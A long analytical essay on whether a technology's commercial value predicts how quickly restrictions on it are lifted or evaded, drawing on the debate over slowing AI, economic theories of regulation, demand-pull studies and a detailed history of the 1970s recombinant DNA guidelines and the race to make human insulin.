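# Commercial value and demand as predictors of whether technology slowdowns last

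## The claim that valuable technologies escape their restrictions

Governments, funders and professional bodies have often restricted new technologies because they thought them dangerous, immoral or disruptive. Some of these restrictions were soon loosened or lifted. In the mid-1970s biologists agreed to put off certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, and by the early 1980s they were free to do most of them. The United States dropped most of its export controls on strong encryption in 2000, after less than ten years of dispute. Other restrictions lasted for decades, including Europe's limits on genetically modified crops and the American ban on supersonic airliners over land.

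A common explanation is that buyers badly wanted the first pair of technologies and could do without the second. Stated testably, the claim is that the higher a technology's commercial value, the sooner governments repeal or loosen a restriction on it, or users get around it. The claim has become part of the debate about AI because, if it is true without exception, proposals to slow the most capable AI systems are close to hopeless.

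### The terms

A city's quarrel over rental scooters is enough to show what the main terms mean. A *restriction* is a law, official rule, funding condition, moratorium or enforced professional norm that limits the development or use of a technology: here, a bylaw that allows only 500 scooters on the streets. A *slowdown* is a period in which people develop or adopt a technology more slowly than they would have without a restriction or some other shock. If riders take 300,000 trips this year and would have taken a million without the bylaw, the city has a slowdown, even if trips are up on last year. The slowdown is *lasting* if it still holds activity well below the unrestricted level ten years on. A cap that the council lifts after two summers, with ridership catching up by the third, does not qualify. (For AI one or two years may matter, so there the period always needs stating.)

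*Commercial value* is what buyers will pay for a technology and its products beyond what they would pay for the next best alternative. If a commuter would pay €4 for a scooter ride and €3 for the bus, the scooter ride has a commercial value of €1. If the bus drivers strike and the commuter has no other alternative, its commercial value is €4. *Social value* is the total benefit to everyone, including benefits that nobody can charge for, such as quieter streets when commuters leave their cars at home. *Capturable value* is the part of the social value that an identifiable firm, investor or government can collect. The scooter company can collect fares, but it can't charge residents for the quieter streets. *Demand pull* is the effect of buyers' demand on how much firms invest and on the pressure to permit the technology. For example, high demand for scooters may lead the company to buy more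 of them and lobby the council.

### The argument from Mechanize

The general idea is older than the current AI boom. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quotes his sketch of how scientists use a similar idea to argue against funding cuts, a position he seems to reject. The scientists in the sketch argue that the more powerful a capability is, the more certain it is that somebody, somewhere, will want to build it.

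The boldest recent version of this claim comes from the three founders of Mechanize, an American start-up. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not keep from reaching the valley floor. They begin by arguing that nobody chooses the order of invention, and that a technology appears soon after its prerequisites do. As evidence, they note that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. They also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish had each arrived at irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies before they met.

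That argument is about invention when nobody is trying to stop it. To cover deliberate restriction, Barnett and colleagues also argue that restraint is easy when a substitute does the job about as well for nearly the same price. Americans could nearly give up on new nuclear power because they had coal, oil, gas and dams. Nuclear power produced a great deal of electricity but had little commercial value in the sense used above, because its advantage over the next best source was small. Nuclear weapons have no conventional equal, so Barnett and colleagues consider them the proper test, and many countries built them despite international efforts at control.

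They concede that human cloning is harder to explain, because no close substitute accounts for why nobody does it. They answer that even a fully developed cloning technique would need many decades, perhaps centuries, to give a country a competitive edge, and that only about one human generation has passed since cloning became feasible. This narrows their claim to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", against which they say restraint fails. They add three historical failures: Catholic monarchies' censorship of the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and the American campaign against strong encryption, which they say collapsed within five years. In their view, AI belongs with these because a machine can in principle do any task, and a country that abstained would quickly fall behind.

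The authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Their company, Mechanize, sells AI laboratories simulated workplaces in which models learn to do jobs by trial and error, and it says its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published at the company's launch, measures its potential market by total wages, which it puts at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. The essay on inevitability closes with a job advertisement. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine the examples closely. The printing press is a weak example. Barnett and colleagues count the censorship as a failure because Protestantism kept growing, but that growth is little evidence of how much printing the censors prevented.

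A bigger difficulty is that the essay concedes that delay and regulation may be possible. It claims only that we can't give up a technology altogether. A ban that held for thirty years and then collapsed would fit that claim, and it would also be a lasting slowdown, three times as long as a ten-year one. So even if the essay is right, it doesn't follow that a slowdown of two or ten years must fail.

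### Drago's reply and the problem of hindsight

Luke Drago also has a commercial interest in the argument, as a founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to work on behalf of individual people and not to replace them. In *Technocalvinism*, he complains that the Mechanize essay begins with the claim that technologies in general emerge almost spontaneously, but halfway through narrows it to those that confer a decisive advantage. The general version is easy to attack. Drago points out that Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on children's toys but never on carts, though they had built roads and had porters who could have pushed a barrow. He calls the narrow version unfalsifiable, because whenever people restrain a technology, defenders of the claim can say that its advantage was not decisive after all, and so they judge its usefulness by whether it was restrained.

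This second objection is the relevant one, and it is a valid criticism of the treatment of cloning. It does less damage to the testable form of the claim, provided that someone estimates a technology's value before looking at how the restriction turned out.

Drago's main example, renewable energy, seems to me to show something different from what he wants it to show. Governments and investors paid for wind and solar power long before either could compete with fossil fuels on cost, as both now do. That is good evidence that people can steer technology, but it doesn't show a restriction holding against strong demand. It also shows that a close substitute need not arise by luck. A government that wants a restriction to last can pay for an alternative, which lowers the commercial value of the restricted technology.

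Another reply is that even if a technology is certain to arrive, when it arrives and under what rules can matter a great deal. *Water Above the Ocean*, written by a self-described technodeterminist, compares this to the British Empire, which it says Britain was bound to lose. Canada separated slowly, while the partition of India left hundreds of thousands dead. Believing that a technology is inevitable may also help make it so. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people who expect AI to transform society feel pressure to get there first. A government that thinks restraint is hopeless has little reason to try it, and its rivals will notice that it sees no point in restraint.

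### Lists of restraint

Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, answers the claim with a list of technologies. She guesses that each has substantial economic value and that worries about safety or ethics have drastically slowed its research or uptake. The list includes nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population), human cloning and embryo editing, new recreational drugs, geoengineering, weapons of mass destruction and much medical research. Her most specific example is vaccines against strep A bacteria. American regulators barred human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

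She also gives an example of slow development without any restriction. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people suppose.

She offers guesses and puts no figure on the value of any item. She wonders in passing whether the weapons are useful at all. The list also includes the recombinant DNA moratorium, which was short. The strep A vaccine shows why social and commercial value need to be separated. Most people who die of strep A live in poor countries and could pay little for protection, so this may be a case of a restriction lasting despite enormous social value but only modest commercial value.

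Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected far more candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. In an undated forum comment he counted about 160, though he said many still needed much more analysis. His published sketch, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), reports that most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered ended without a bomb. This counts against Mechanize's argument, which treats nuclear weapons as the true test, although some of those states could rely on an ally's arsenal as a kind of substitute. In a commercial case, English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. If that account is right, the belief alone was enough to hold back a profitable machine.

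Most of the sketch, though, concerns weapons and state projects such as nuclear-powered aircraft, orbital missile defences and a Soviet computer network. Governments were the only customers for these, so they provide little evidence about buyers' demand. Maas rightly warns that historians overlook technologies nobody built, or assume that they never worked. But a collection of cases of restraint leaves out the technologies that escaped, just as the Mechanize examples largely leave out the cases of restraint. We can't estimate from either set how often valuable technologies escape their restrictions.

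Some people who want AI restraint to be possible accept part of the claim. Maas lists features that helped past efforts at restraint, such as a long development path with no profitable product along the way, and finds them missing or weaker in AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for the ability to halt dangerous AI worldwide, but acknowledges that the historical parallels often involve "technology with modest short-term benefits". AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, however, argues that strong social norms can sometimes constrain even valuable technologies.

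### The main cases

Five episodes carry most of the evidence on commercial technologies.

- **Recombinant DNA.** Leading biologists called in 1974 for a pause on some gene-splicing experiments, and the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the work it funded in 1976. It relaxed them in stages over the next few years, as the first biotechnology companies were forming.
- **New medicines.** Since 1962 American law has required a company to prove that a drug works, as well as that it is safe, before selling it. The requirement stands, but patients and companies have pressed the regulator into answering faster.
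- **Strong encryption.** In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and controlled its export. Programmers spread it over the internet anyway, and the software industry lobbied until the government gave way.
- **Genetic engineering in Europe.** European governments blocked new genetically modified crops from the late 1990s, and farmers there still grow very few. Over the same years European patients used insulin from genetically engineered microbes with hardly a protest.
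- **Supersonic airliners.** The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the sonic boom. Only two airlines ever bought Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic jet, and historians can still argue over whether the ban killed the market or there was none to kill.

### What "fails" can mean

A restriction may be called a failure because it was eventually repealed, even if the repeal came very late. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg lists Canada's margarine ban, for which the dairy industry lobbied, among the less successful attempts to control a technology. By his dates, the ban lasted from 1886 to 1949, so it would have seemed effective to anyone hoping to sell margarine in Canada in 1890.

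A rule may also stay in place while the delays it causes shrink, as with medicines. Companies must still run clinical trials, so part of the slowdown remains, and how much has to be measured.

A restriction may also stay in force while people evade it. *Routing around* a restriction means getting the technology by moving abroad, using an exempt channel, breaking the rule or redesigning the product. Congress barred federal money in 1996 for research that creates or destroys human embryos, and Sandberg describes how private funders and individual states paid for stem cell work instead. After decades of prohibition, recreational drugs are still widely produced and used, and smugglers and illicit chemists have kept innovating, but scientific research on the same drugs shrank drastically. Sandberg thinks it is typical for bans to limit research and commercialisation more than the technology itself,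 because researchers work in the open and depend on grants and reputation, and businesses try to avoid lawsuits. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* makes the related point that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop the spread of something that already exists.

### What would count against the claim

A fair test of this claim needs a measure of a technology's value that does not depend on whether the restriction lasted. One such measure is *proven value*, based on sales and use before the restriction or in a country without one. Another is *expected value*, what people forecast the technology will earn. Such forecasts are often wrong, but they are often the only evidence available for a new technology. Without an independent measure, a test cannot guard against *reverse causation*, because the restriction itself may have caused the low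 value that people later cite to explain why the restriction lasted.

The strongest counterexample would be a technology that buyers were already paying heavily for, that had no close substitute, and whose use, including use that evaded the restriction, was still well below the unrestricted level ten years later. One such case would refute the claim that valuable technologies always escape their restrictions. Refuting the weaker claim that they tend to escape would take a pattern of restrictions on valuable technologies lasting about as long as restrictions on worthless ones. Quick escapes by technologies that hardly anybody wanted would also count against the weaker claim.

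Restrictions may also fail because a technology is easy to copy or to develop out of sight. Sandberg's survey suggests that bans fail when there are strong incentives to get the technology, and also when people can develop it in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor. Bans can work when few people want the technology, when a single authority decides, or when the equipment is large, expensive and visible. Encryption was both valuable and easy to copy, so we can't tell which property allowed it to escape. Technologies with only one of these properties are more informative. The most capable AI is an example, because demand for it is strong but the data centres that train it are very hard to hide.

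## How commercial value turns into pressure on a restriction

High demand weakens a restriction only if someone acts on it, by lobbying a legislature, suing a regulator, moving a factory abroad or breaking the law, and they need a reason to take on the expense or risk. In the city that allows only 500 scooters, people want more rides than those scooters can supply. The scooter company expects that it would collect the fares for the extra rides, so each month of the cap costs it money. It may buy more scooters in advance and lobby the council, challenge the bylaw in court, move to the next town, or rent out electric bicycles, which the bylaw doesn't cover. If any of this works, the council changes the rule or people get their rides despite it.

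### Where the chain can break

Demand for a technology doesn't turn into commercial pressure on a restriction if the people who want the technology can't pay for it, as with most of those who need a strep A vaccine. The same is true if no firm or government can charge the people who benefit, as with geoengineering, which might benefit billions.

Even a company that can profit from a technology may lose little by waiting. During the covid pandemic, researchers could have tested vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers, but ethical norms and review boards stood in the way. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have brought vaccines forward by over a month, which would have prevented thousands of deaths and been worth billions of dollars, perhaps trillions. But it's unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna could have captured that value, because demand for vaccines was not changing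 very quickly. Presumably they could sell most of the same doses a month later. AI Impacts considers this kind of uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation.

When a restriction loses a company money, it comes under pressure only if the company can act against it. When a technology is new, the firms that would profit from it may not exist yet, while the firms it would displace already have lobbyists. A company that can easily relocate may not bother to lobby. If it leaves and supplies customers elsewhere, the restriction loses a well-funded opponent, so the slowdown at home may last longer.

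Officials may also refuse to give way. AI Impacts points out that regulators get blamed if they approve something that goes badly, but get little credit if it goes well, and nobody holds them to account for rejecting something good. They therefore have reason to resist a great deal of lobbying. If a company then tries to evade the rule, its equipment may be too large or conspicuous to hide.

### What a delay is worth

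A simple formula shows why a technology's total value is a poor guide to the pressure on a restriction. The loss from delay is

**L = s × V × d**

where V is what the technology is worth to everyone in a year, s is the share of this that one organised party can capture, and d is the number of years of delay. To get rid of the restriction, that party will spend at most

**L × Δp**

where Δp is the increase in the chance of repeal that the spending buys.

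If a technology is worth $100 billion a year and its maker can capture 1% of that, a year's delay costs the maker $1 billion. If another technology is worth $5 billion a year and its maker can capture 40%, the same delay costs that maker $2 billion. The second maker has twice the incentive to fight the delay, even though its technology is worth a twentieth as much. A lobbying campaign that would raise the chance of avoiding the delay from 20% to 25% is worth up to $50 million to the first maker and up to $100 million to the second.

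The number of companies matters too. Suppose the 40% is split equally among 400 firms instead of held by one. Each firm loses $5 million from the delay, so the same campaign is worth only $250,000 to each, and each would benefit even if only the others paid for it. A campaign costing $10 million would be a bargain for the whole industry, but it won't happen unless a trade association can get enough firms to contribute.

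The formula treats every year as equally valuable and assumes that the company loses the delayed sales for good, which may not have been true of the vaccines. It also implies that a longer restriction always costs its opponents more, but a small company facing a ten-year wait may go bankrupt and stop lobbying. The spending limit is only a maximum, since a company that can win cheaply will spend less. The formula also omits firms that profit from the restriction, which can do the same calculation and spend money to keep it.

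### Evidence that demand draws investment

Economists have studied the early part of the chain for decades. Jacob Schmookler made the best-known case for demand pull in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), where he argued that people invent mainly for gain. As Scherer (1982) explains in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, Schmookler assumed that the ability to invent is widespread and that inventors turn to whatever pays. A larger market therefore attracts more invention, partly because inventions for it earn more and partly because more inventive people come across its problems.

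To test this, Schmookler counted American patents on machinery and other capital goods and sorted them by the industry that would use them. His data covered up to 23 industries, including railways, sugar, glass and tobacco, over various periods between 1936 and 1950. Inventions rose roughly in proportion to an industry's investment, and differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92% of the differences in patents. When he sorted a different set of patents by the industry that had made the invention, differences in that industry's sales accounted for about 43%. He concluded that demand has more influence on what inventions are for, and that scientific knowledge has a large influence on who invents, because chemical and electronics firms produce more inventions per dollar of sales.

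Schmookler's capital goods sample covered only 6 to 8% of American patents and leaned towards old industries such as clothing, timber and paper. Scherer repeated the analysis with patents that 443 large corporations obtained in 1976 and 1977, matched to 245 manufacturing industries. In Scherer's data, investment accounted for about 54% of the variation in capital goods inventions, while measures of demand accounted for only 15 to 20% of the variation in inventions of industrial materials. Demand still mattered, but much less than Schmookler's figures suggested.

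By then other researchers had gone much further than Schmookler and concluded from studies of individual firms that demand was the dominant influence on innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed these studies and found many of the conclusions invalid. Their main objection was that the studies defined demand so broadly that it included influences that had little to do with what buyers would pay. The studies also addressed different questions, so their results didn't support a single finding. According to a summary on AcaWiki, a wiki about academic papers, Mowery and Rosenberg also complained that researchers chose their cases by outcome, left out basic research and confused the spread of inventions with invention itself. Products that sold well presumably met a demand, but that doesn't explain why anybody was able to invent them.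 Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that demand is necessary for innovation but denied that it is sufficient.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a good invention enlarges its own market. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) addresses this by using the ageing of the American baby boomers. Young people use more antibiotics, for instance, and the middle-aged use more antivirals. As the boomers aged, the market for some drugs grew and for others shrank, for reasons unrelated to pharmaceutical research.

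Acemoglu and Linn sorted drugs into 33 categories. They used a household survey of about 28,000 people a year from 1996 to 1998 to calculate the share of its income that each age group spent on each category. To estimate each category's potential market, they applied those shares to each age group's total income from 1970 to 2000. They held the shares fixed so that a successful new drug couldn't inflate the estimate of its own market. They compared these potential markets with the drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in each five-year period, allowing for permanent differences between categories, such as some diseases being harder to treat.

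They found that a 1% increase in the potential market led to about 6% more new drugs, counting cheap copies of existing ones, and about 4% more without the copies. The increase was 4 to 6% for the 442 drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market. These effects look implausibly large because they are measured against potential market size, which is what sales would be if only the number and incomes of people in each age group changed. Separate data suggested that actual sales grew by about 4% when the potential market grew by 1%, so new drugs increased roughly in line with actual sales. The results held up when they allowed for advances in biotechnology and other influences on the supply of drugs, although they note that the extra drugs may have been less useful than the average one.

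New drug ingredients responded most strongly to the current market and to the market five years ahead. Since getting from research to approval usually took 10 to 15 years, Acemoglu and Linn infer that companies respond to expected changes in demand 10 to 20 years in advance. Investors may therefore already oppose a restriction on an early-stage technology if they expect a market for it.

This is good evidence that demand attracts investment, but not that it removes rules. The American requirement to prove that a drug works stayed in force throughout the thirty years, and companies in growing markets got more drugs approved under it. Acemoglu and Linn do mention that demand could affect the approval process, because the FDA may be quicker to approve drugs that are more profitable. If so, some of the effect they measured could come from quicker approval rather than more research, but their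 data couldn't show whether it did.

### How interest groups move rules

Investment certainly creates people with something to lose. The economic theory of regulation tries to explain when such people get their way. Its founding paper, Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), treats rules as something that industries demand and politicians supply. In return, an industry offers votes and resources, including campaign contributions and jobs for party workers. Most voters don't resist, because a policy harms each of them too little to justify the effort of learning about it. Stigler's example is America's limits on oil imports, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. He was sure that an informed public would have voted them down.

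A small group with a lot at stake per member therefore tends to beat a large group with little at stake per member. ProMarket (2021) traces this idea to the economist Mancur Olson, who studied why small groups organise more easily. This is why the formula above has to use the share that one organised party can capture. Ten million customers who would each gain $50 a year from a new product have $500 million a year at stake in total, but hardly any will write to a legislator about it.

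Customers with a larger stake can matter a great deal, though. Stigler's study of trucks comes close to a direct test of whether demand loosens restrictions. In the 1920s trucks began to take freight from the railways, and by the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight. Railways had influenced some of these laws. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Stigler expected looser limits where many farmers owned trucks, because farmers were politically powerful. He also expected looser limits where the roads were good and where rail journeys were long, because trucks threatened the railways less on long journeys.

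All three predictions held. Other things being equal, a state with 100 more farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers let four-wheeled trucks weigh about 3,400 pounds more. Together, the three factors accounted for half of the variation between states in weight limits for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled trucks. This fits the claim that demand weakens restrictions, but farmers may also have bought more trucks in states that already allowed heavy ones. Stigler acknowledges this kind of problem for roads, and it applies equally to trucks.

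Stigler's paper makes it sound as if the best-organised group wins outright. Sam Peltzman, a former student of his who had already published a study of American drug approvals, showed why it usually doesn't. In the model in Peltzman (1976), *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, a politician decides how many people to favour, and how much to take from everyone else on their behalf, so as to win the largest possible majority:

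**M = n × f − (N − n) × h**

Here N is the number of voters, n is the number who benefit, f is the net probability that a beneficiary supports the politician, and h is the net probability that a loser opposes the politician. Favouring more people adds potential supporters but gives each a smaller gain, and so less reason to vote. As the politician takes more from the losers, f rises more and more slowly while h rises faster and faster. The politician stops when taking one more dollar would lose as many votes as it won.

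Peltzman concludes that even if a single group receives all the benefits of regulation, it gets less than it would from an agent working only for that group. Politicians can also divide a group by favouring some of its members and charging others. This would help explain why the states limited the weight of trucks instead of banning them. It also suggests that commercial pressure will often produce an exemption, a higher limit or a faster procedure while the restriction stays in place.

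### Companies that profit from a restriction

So far, commercial interests have mostly favored repeal. But Stigler thought that every industry with enough political power would try to keep new competitors out. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938, and federal control over deposit insurance had reduced the rate of new bank openings by 60%. Industries also try to suppress substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine. They may even prefer a restriction to a subsidy. Stigler argued that oil refiners preferred import quotas to cash because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery.

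A technology's value therefore has an uncertain effect on the politics. The more buyers want the new product, the more its maker loses from delay, but the more the makers of the old product may lose if it arrives. In the earlier example, a company stood to gain $2 billion from avoiding a year's delay. If its product would cost an equally well-organised established industry $3 billion a year in profits, the restriction's supporters will have the larger budget. A restriction on a very valuable technology could therefore last, partly because commercial interests support it. A government's own stake can also work for or against the restriction, depending on whether it already owns part of the old industry or expects to gain taxes or military power from the new technology.

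Stigler claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A ProMarket assessment for the paper's fiftieth anniversary calls this overclaiming, and the main cases in this debate support that criticism. Neither biotechnology companies nor supersonic aircraft makers asked for the restrictions on their work. In an essay for the same anniversary, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman pointed out that industries invariably resisted the new environmental and safety rules being introduced when Stigler's paper appeared. He proposed separating how a regulation is created from how it works afterwards. Industry often fights the creation of a regulation and loses, but then usually has a prominent role in what the regulator does.

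Companies may come to value a rule they once opposed. Large companies can bear the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective more easily than small ones. Conversable Economist makes the same point about the American banking reforms of 2010, whose administrative costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. A company that has already paid to comply has less reason to want repeal, because repeal would let in competitors who hadn't paid. It may still lobby for quicker decisions. So even when demand for a product is strong, the industry may want to keep the restriction and make it less of a nuisance.

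Organised incumbents don't always win either. In the late 1970s the United States deregulated transport and securities brokerage despite considerable resistance from those industries, including the airlines that the Civil Aeronautics Board had protected for forty years. According to *What caused airline deregulation*, Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk studied these reforms and concluded that economic interests could not explain them. Keeler (1984), in *Theories of regulation and the deregulation movement*, disagreed, arguing that an extended version of Peltzman's theory could easily explain both fifty years of regulation and its removal. Even if he is right, we can't know in advance which outcome to expect from a theory that fits both after the fact. To predict whether a particular restriction will last, we would need to know, before the rule changes, who stands to gain and lose, how much, and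 how well organised they are.

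## Recombinant DNA rules and the first biotechnology companies

The molecular biologists who first restricted gene splicing were also the people who most wanted to use it. Within months of restricting it, two of them were helping their universities to patent it.

A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the instructions for making a protein. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes that leave "sticky" ends, which let them join pieces from different organisms. They could splice an animal gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign gene whenever it divides, and if it can read the gene, it makes the protein. Bacteria carrying the gene for human insulin might produce it in large quantities, at a time when diabetics depended on insulin from pigs and cows.

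Researchers usually did this work with *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his student Janet Mertz hoped to grow the resulting DNA in *E. coli*. A biologist at another laboratory warned Berg that such bacteria could be dangerous if they got into people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

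Two years later another of his students, John Morrow, put frog DNA into bacteria with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The bacteria copied the DNA and made RNA from it. Yi (2025) argues in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that this experiment caused both the alarm and the commercial excitement that followed. Bacteria that accepted frog genes might also accept a tumour virus's genes or the gene for a valuable drug.

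### Rules and money from 1974 to 1982

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria an antibiotic resistance their species lacked or link genes from animal viruses to plasmids. Many scientists were dismayed, but all of them observed the pause, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995).

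About 150 scientists then met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They voted, with four or five hands raised against, to replace the pause with safety rules that matched precautions to the estimated hazard (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). The day after the conference, a new committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted these as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Donald Fredrickson became NIH director that year and spent much of the next three years on recombinant DNA.

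NIH issued guidelines in June 1976 that were stricter than Asilomar's recommendations, as a notice in the Federal Register acknowledged. They banned some experiments and assigned every other kind a physical and a biological safety level. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains both scales. The physical levels ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. The biological levels ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 required K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 required a K-12 strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required confirming this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

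The guidelines were a condition of funding, not a law. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 to put controls into law, but none passed. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes this to divisions within Congress, where some members wanted penalties and others trusted scientists or local governments to handle the matter.

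The table lists the later rule changes alongside the commercial events. The dates for the rules come mainly from *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress. Most of the commercial dates come from Yi and from *Private knowledge and public policy* (1993), a draft proposal for a history of the industry.

| Year | Rules | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | July: biologists call for a pause | November: Stanford files for a patent on gene splicing |
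| 1975 | February: Asilomar replaces the pause with graded precautions | March: the patent office provisionally accepts most of Stanford's claims |
| 1976 | June: NIH issues its guidelines | April: Boyer and Robert Swanson found Genentech |
| 1977 | September: NIH proposes a revision | December: Genentech announces its first human hormone made in bacteria |
| 1978 | December: NIH publishes the revision, in force from January 1979 | September: Genentech and its partners make human insulin in bacteria |
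| 1980 | January and November: NIH lowers the required precautions and cuts paperwork | June: the Supreme Court allows patents on engineered microbes. Genentech sells shares to the public |
| 1981 | July: NIH exempts research with *E. coli* K-12 | About 80 new biotechnology companies start up |
| 1982 | April: NIH adopts a shorter, looser set of rules | Human insulin from bacteria goes on sale |

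Commercial interest in recombinant DNA began at about the same time as the restrictions on it. In May 1974 Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's patent licensing, read in the *New York Times* that spliced bacteria might one day make insulin. He persuaded a hesitant Cohen to apply for a patent, and Stanford filed four months after Cohen and Boyer had signed the letter calling for a pause. Stanford administrators worried about how it looked to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". Berg, who was organising Asilomar, feared that news of the patent application would derail the discussion of safety.

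NIH also made all these changes before any company had sold a drug made by gene splicing, so any commercial pressure on it came from the technology's expected value. Expectations were high by 1980, when Genentech's shares rose from $35 to $89 within twenty minutes of going on sale.

### How far the rules bound companies

The guidelines clearly bound university scientists. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unauthorised gene therapy on two patients in 1980, NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted new ones for three years. Accounts conflict on whether the guidelines also bound private laboratories. Chira wrote in *Red Tape and DNA*, a June 1978 report in Harvard's student newspaper, that private industry could do these experiments with "no imposed restrictions or safeguards". But the National Library of Medicine writes that the FDA and other agencies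 used their regulatory powers to make the few private laboratories in the field follow the guidelines.

Chira was much more accurate about federal rules. In *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that the guidelines were not legally binding on industry and that NIH had no authority to enforce them against companies. The health department could perhaps have imposed them under an old law on communicable diseases, but it declined after its lawyers advised that this might exceed its powers. In December 1978 the FDA announced that it intended to propose regulations, but more than two years later it had published no official policy on products made by genetic engineering. Johnson also describes companies' compliance as voluntary, and the National Library of Medicine's account doesn't name any order that compelled it.

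Private laboratories still faced some legal constraints. Berkeley passed an ordinance requiring private researchers to follow the NIH guidelines. Several other towns, including Princeton and Emeryville, passed similar measures, and Maryland and New York had state laws. A company also needed FDA approval to sell a drug made by gene splicing, even if the drug was identical to one already on the market. If an accident had led to a lawsuit, the court would probably have judged the company's conduct against the guidelines, so a careful company had reason to follow them even where no law required it.

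At first drug companies were unenthusiastic about the idea. *Private knowledge and public policy* quotes an Upjohn spokesman who feared "another wave of bureaucratic intervention", and one from Eli Lilly who said the company would ignore the guidelines where it could guarantee safety itself. The Office of Technology Assessment nevertheless found no evidence that companies had broken the guidelines, although they did not have to report violations.

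The most awkward rule for manufacturers was a general limit of 10 litres on cultures of spliced bacteria. This was enough for experiments but not for commercial production, so a company that wanted to comply had to seek an exemption. In 1980 and early 1981, the NIH committee drew up safety standards for large-scale production and reviewed plans that Genentech and Lilly submitted voluntarily. The committee knew little about industrial fermentation and had no expert on it until January 1981. By then, the volume limit worked more as a permit system than as a barrier. Fredrickson was later pleased that the committee had helped prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory.

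### How the insulin teams got around the rules

Three main teams raced to make human insulin in bacteria, and between them they tried all four ways of getting around a restriction. Under the guidelines, anyone copying the natural human gene needed a P4 laboratory, and very few existed.

After a public dispute over safety in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard took its work to a P4 laboratory in Britain. Yi recounts that the team was limited to cloning rat genes there. Gilbert was also involved with Biogen, a new company.

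Early in 1977 a researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF broke the NIH rules by cloning the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had approved but not yet certified for use, apparently because he didn't know the difference between approval and certification. The laboratory discovered the breach in February, kept working with the clones for a time and eventually destroyed them. An observer who spent months in Boyer's laboratory at the same university wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

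Genentech redesigned its product to avoid the strictest guidelines, which applied to natural animal DNA because a fragment might carry an unknown virus or a cancer gene. Boyer, who had seen breaches derail other projects and did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, decided to build the insulin gene from chemicals instead. In February 1977 he arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, at a hospital in southern California, to do this under contract. Riggs later said the controversy had changed the plan. By December the partners had produced somatostatin, a small human hormone, and in September 1978 they produced insulin. Lilly then signed a contract with Genentech.

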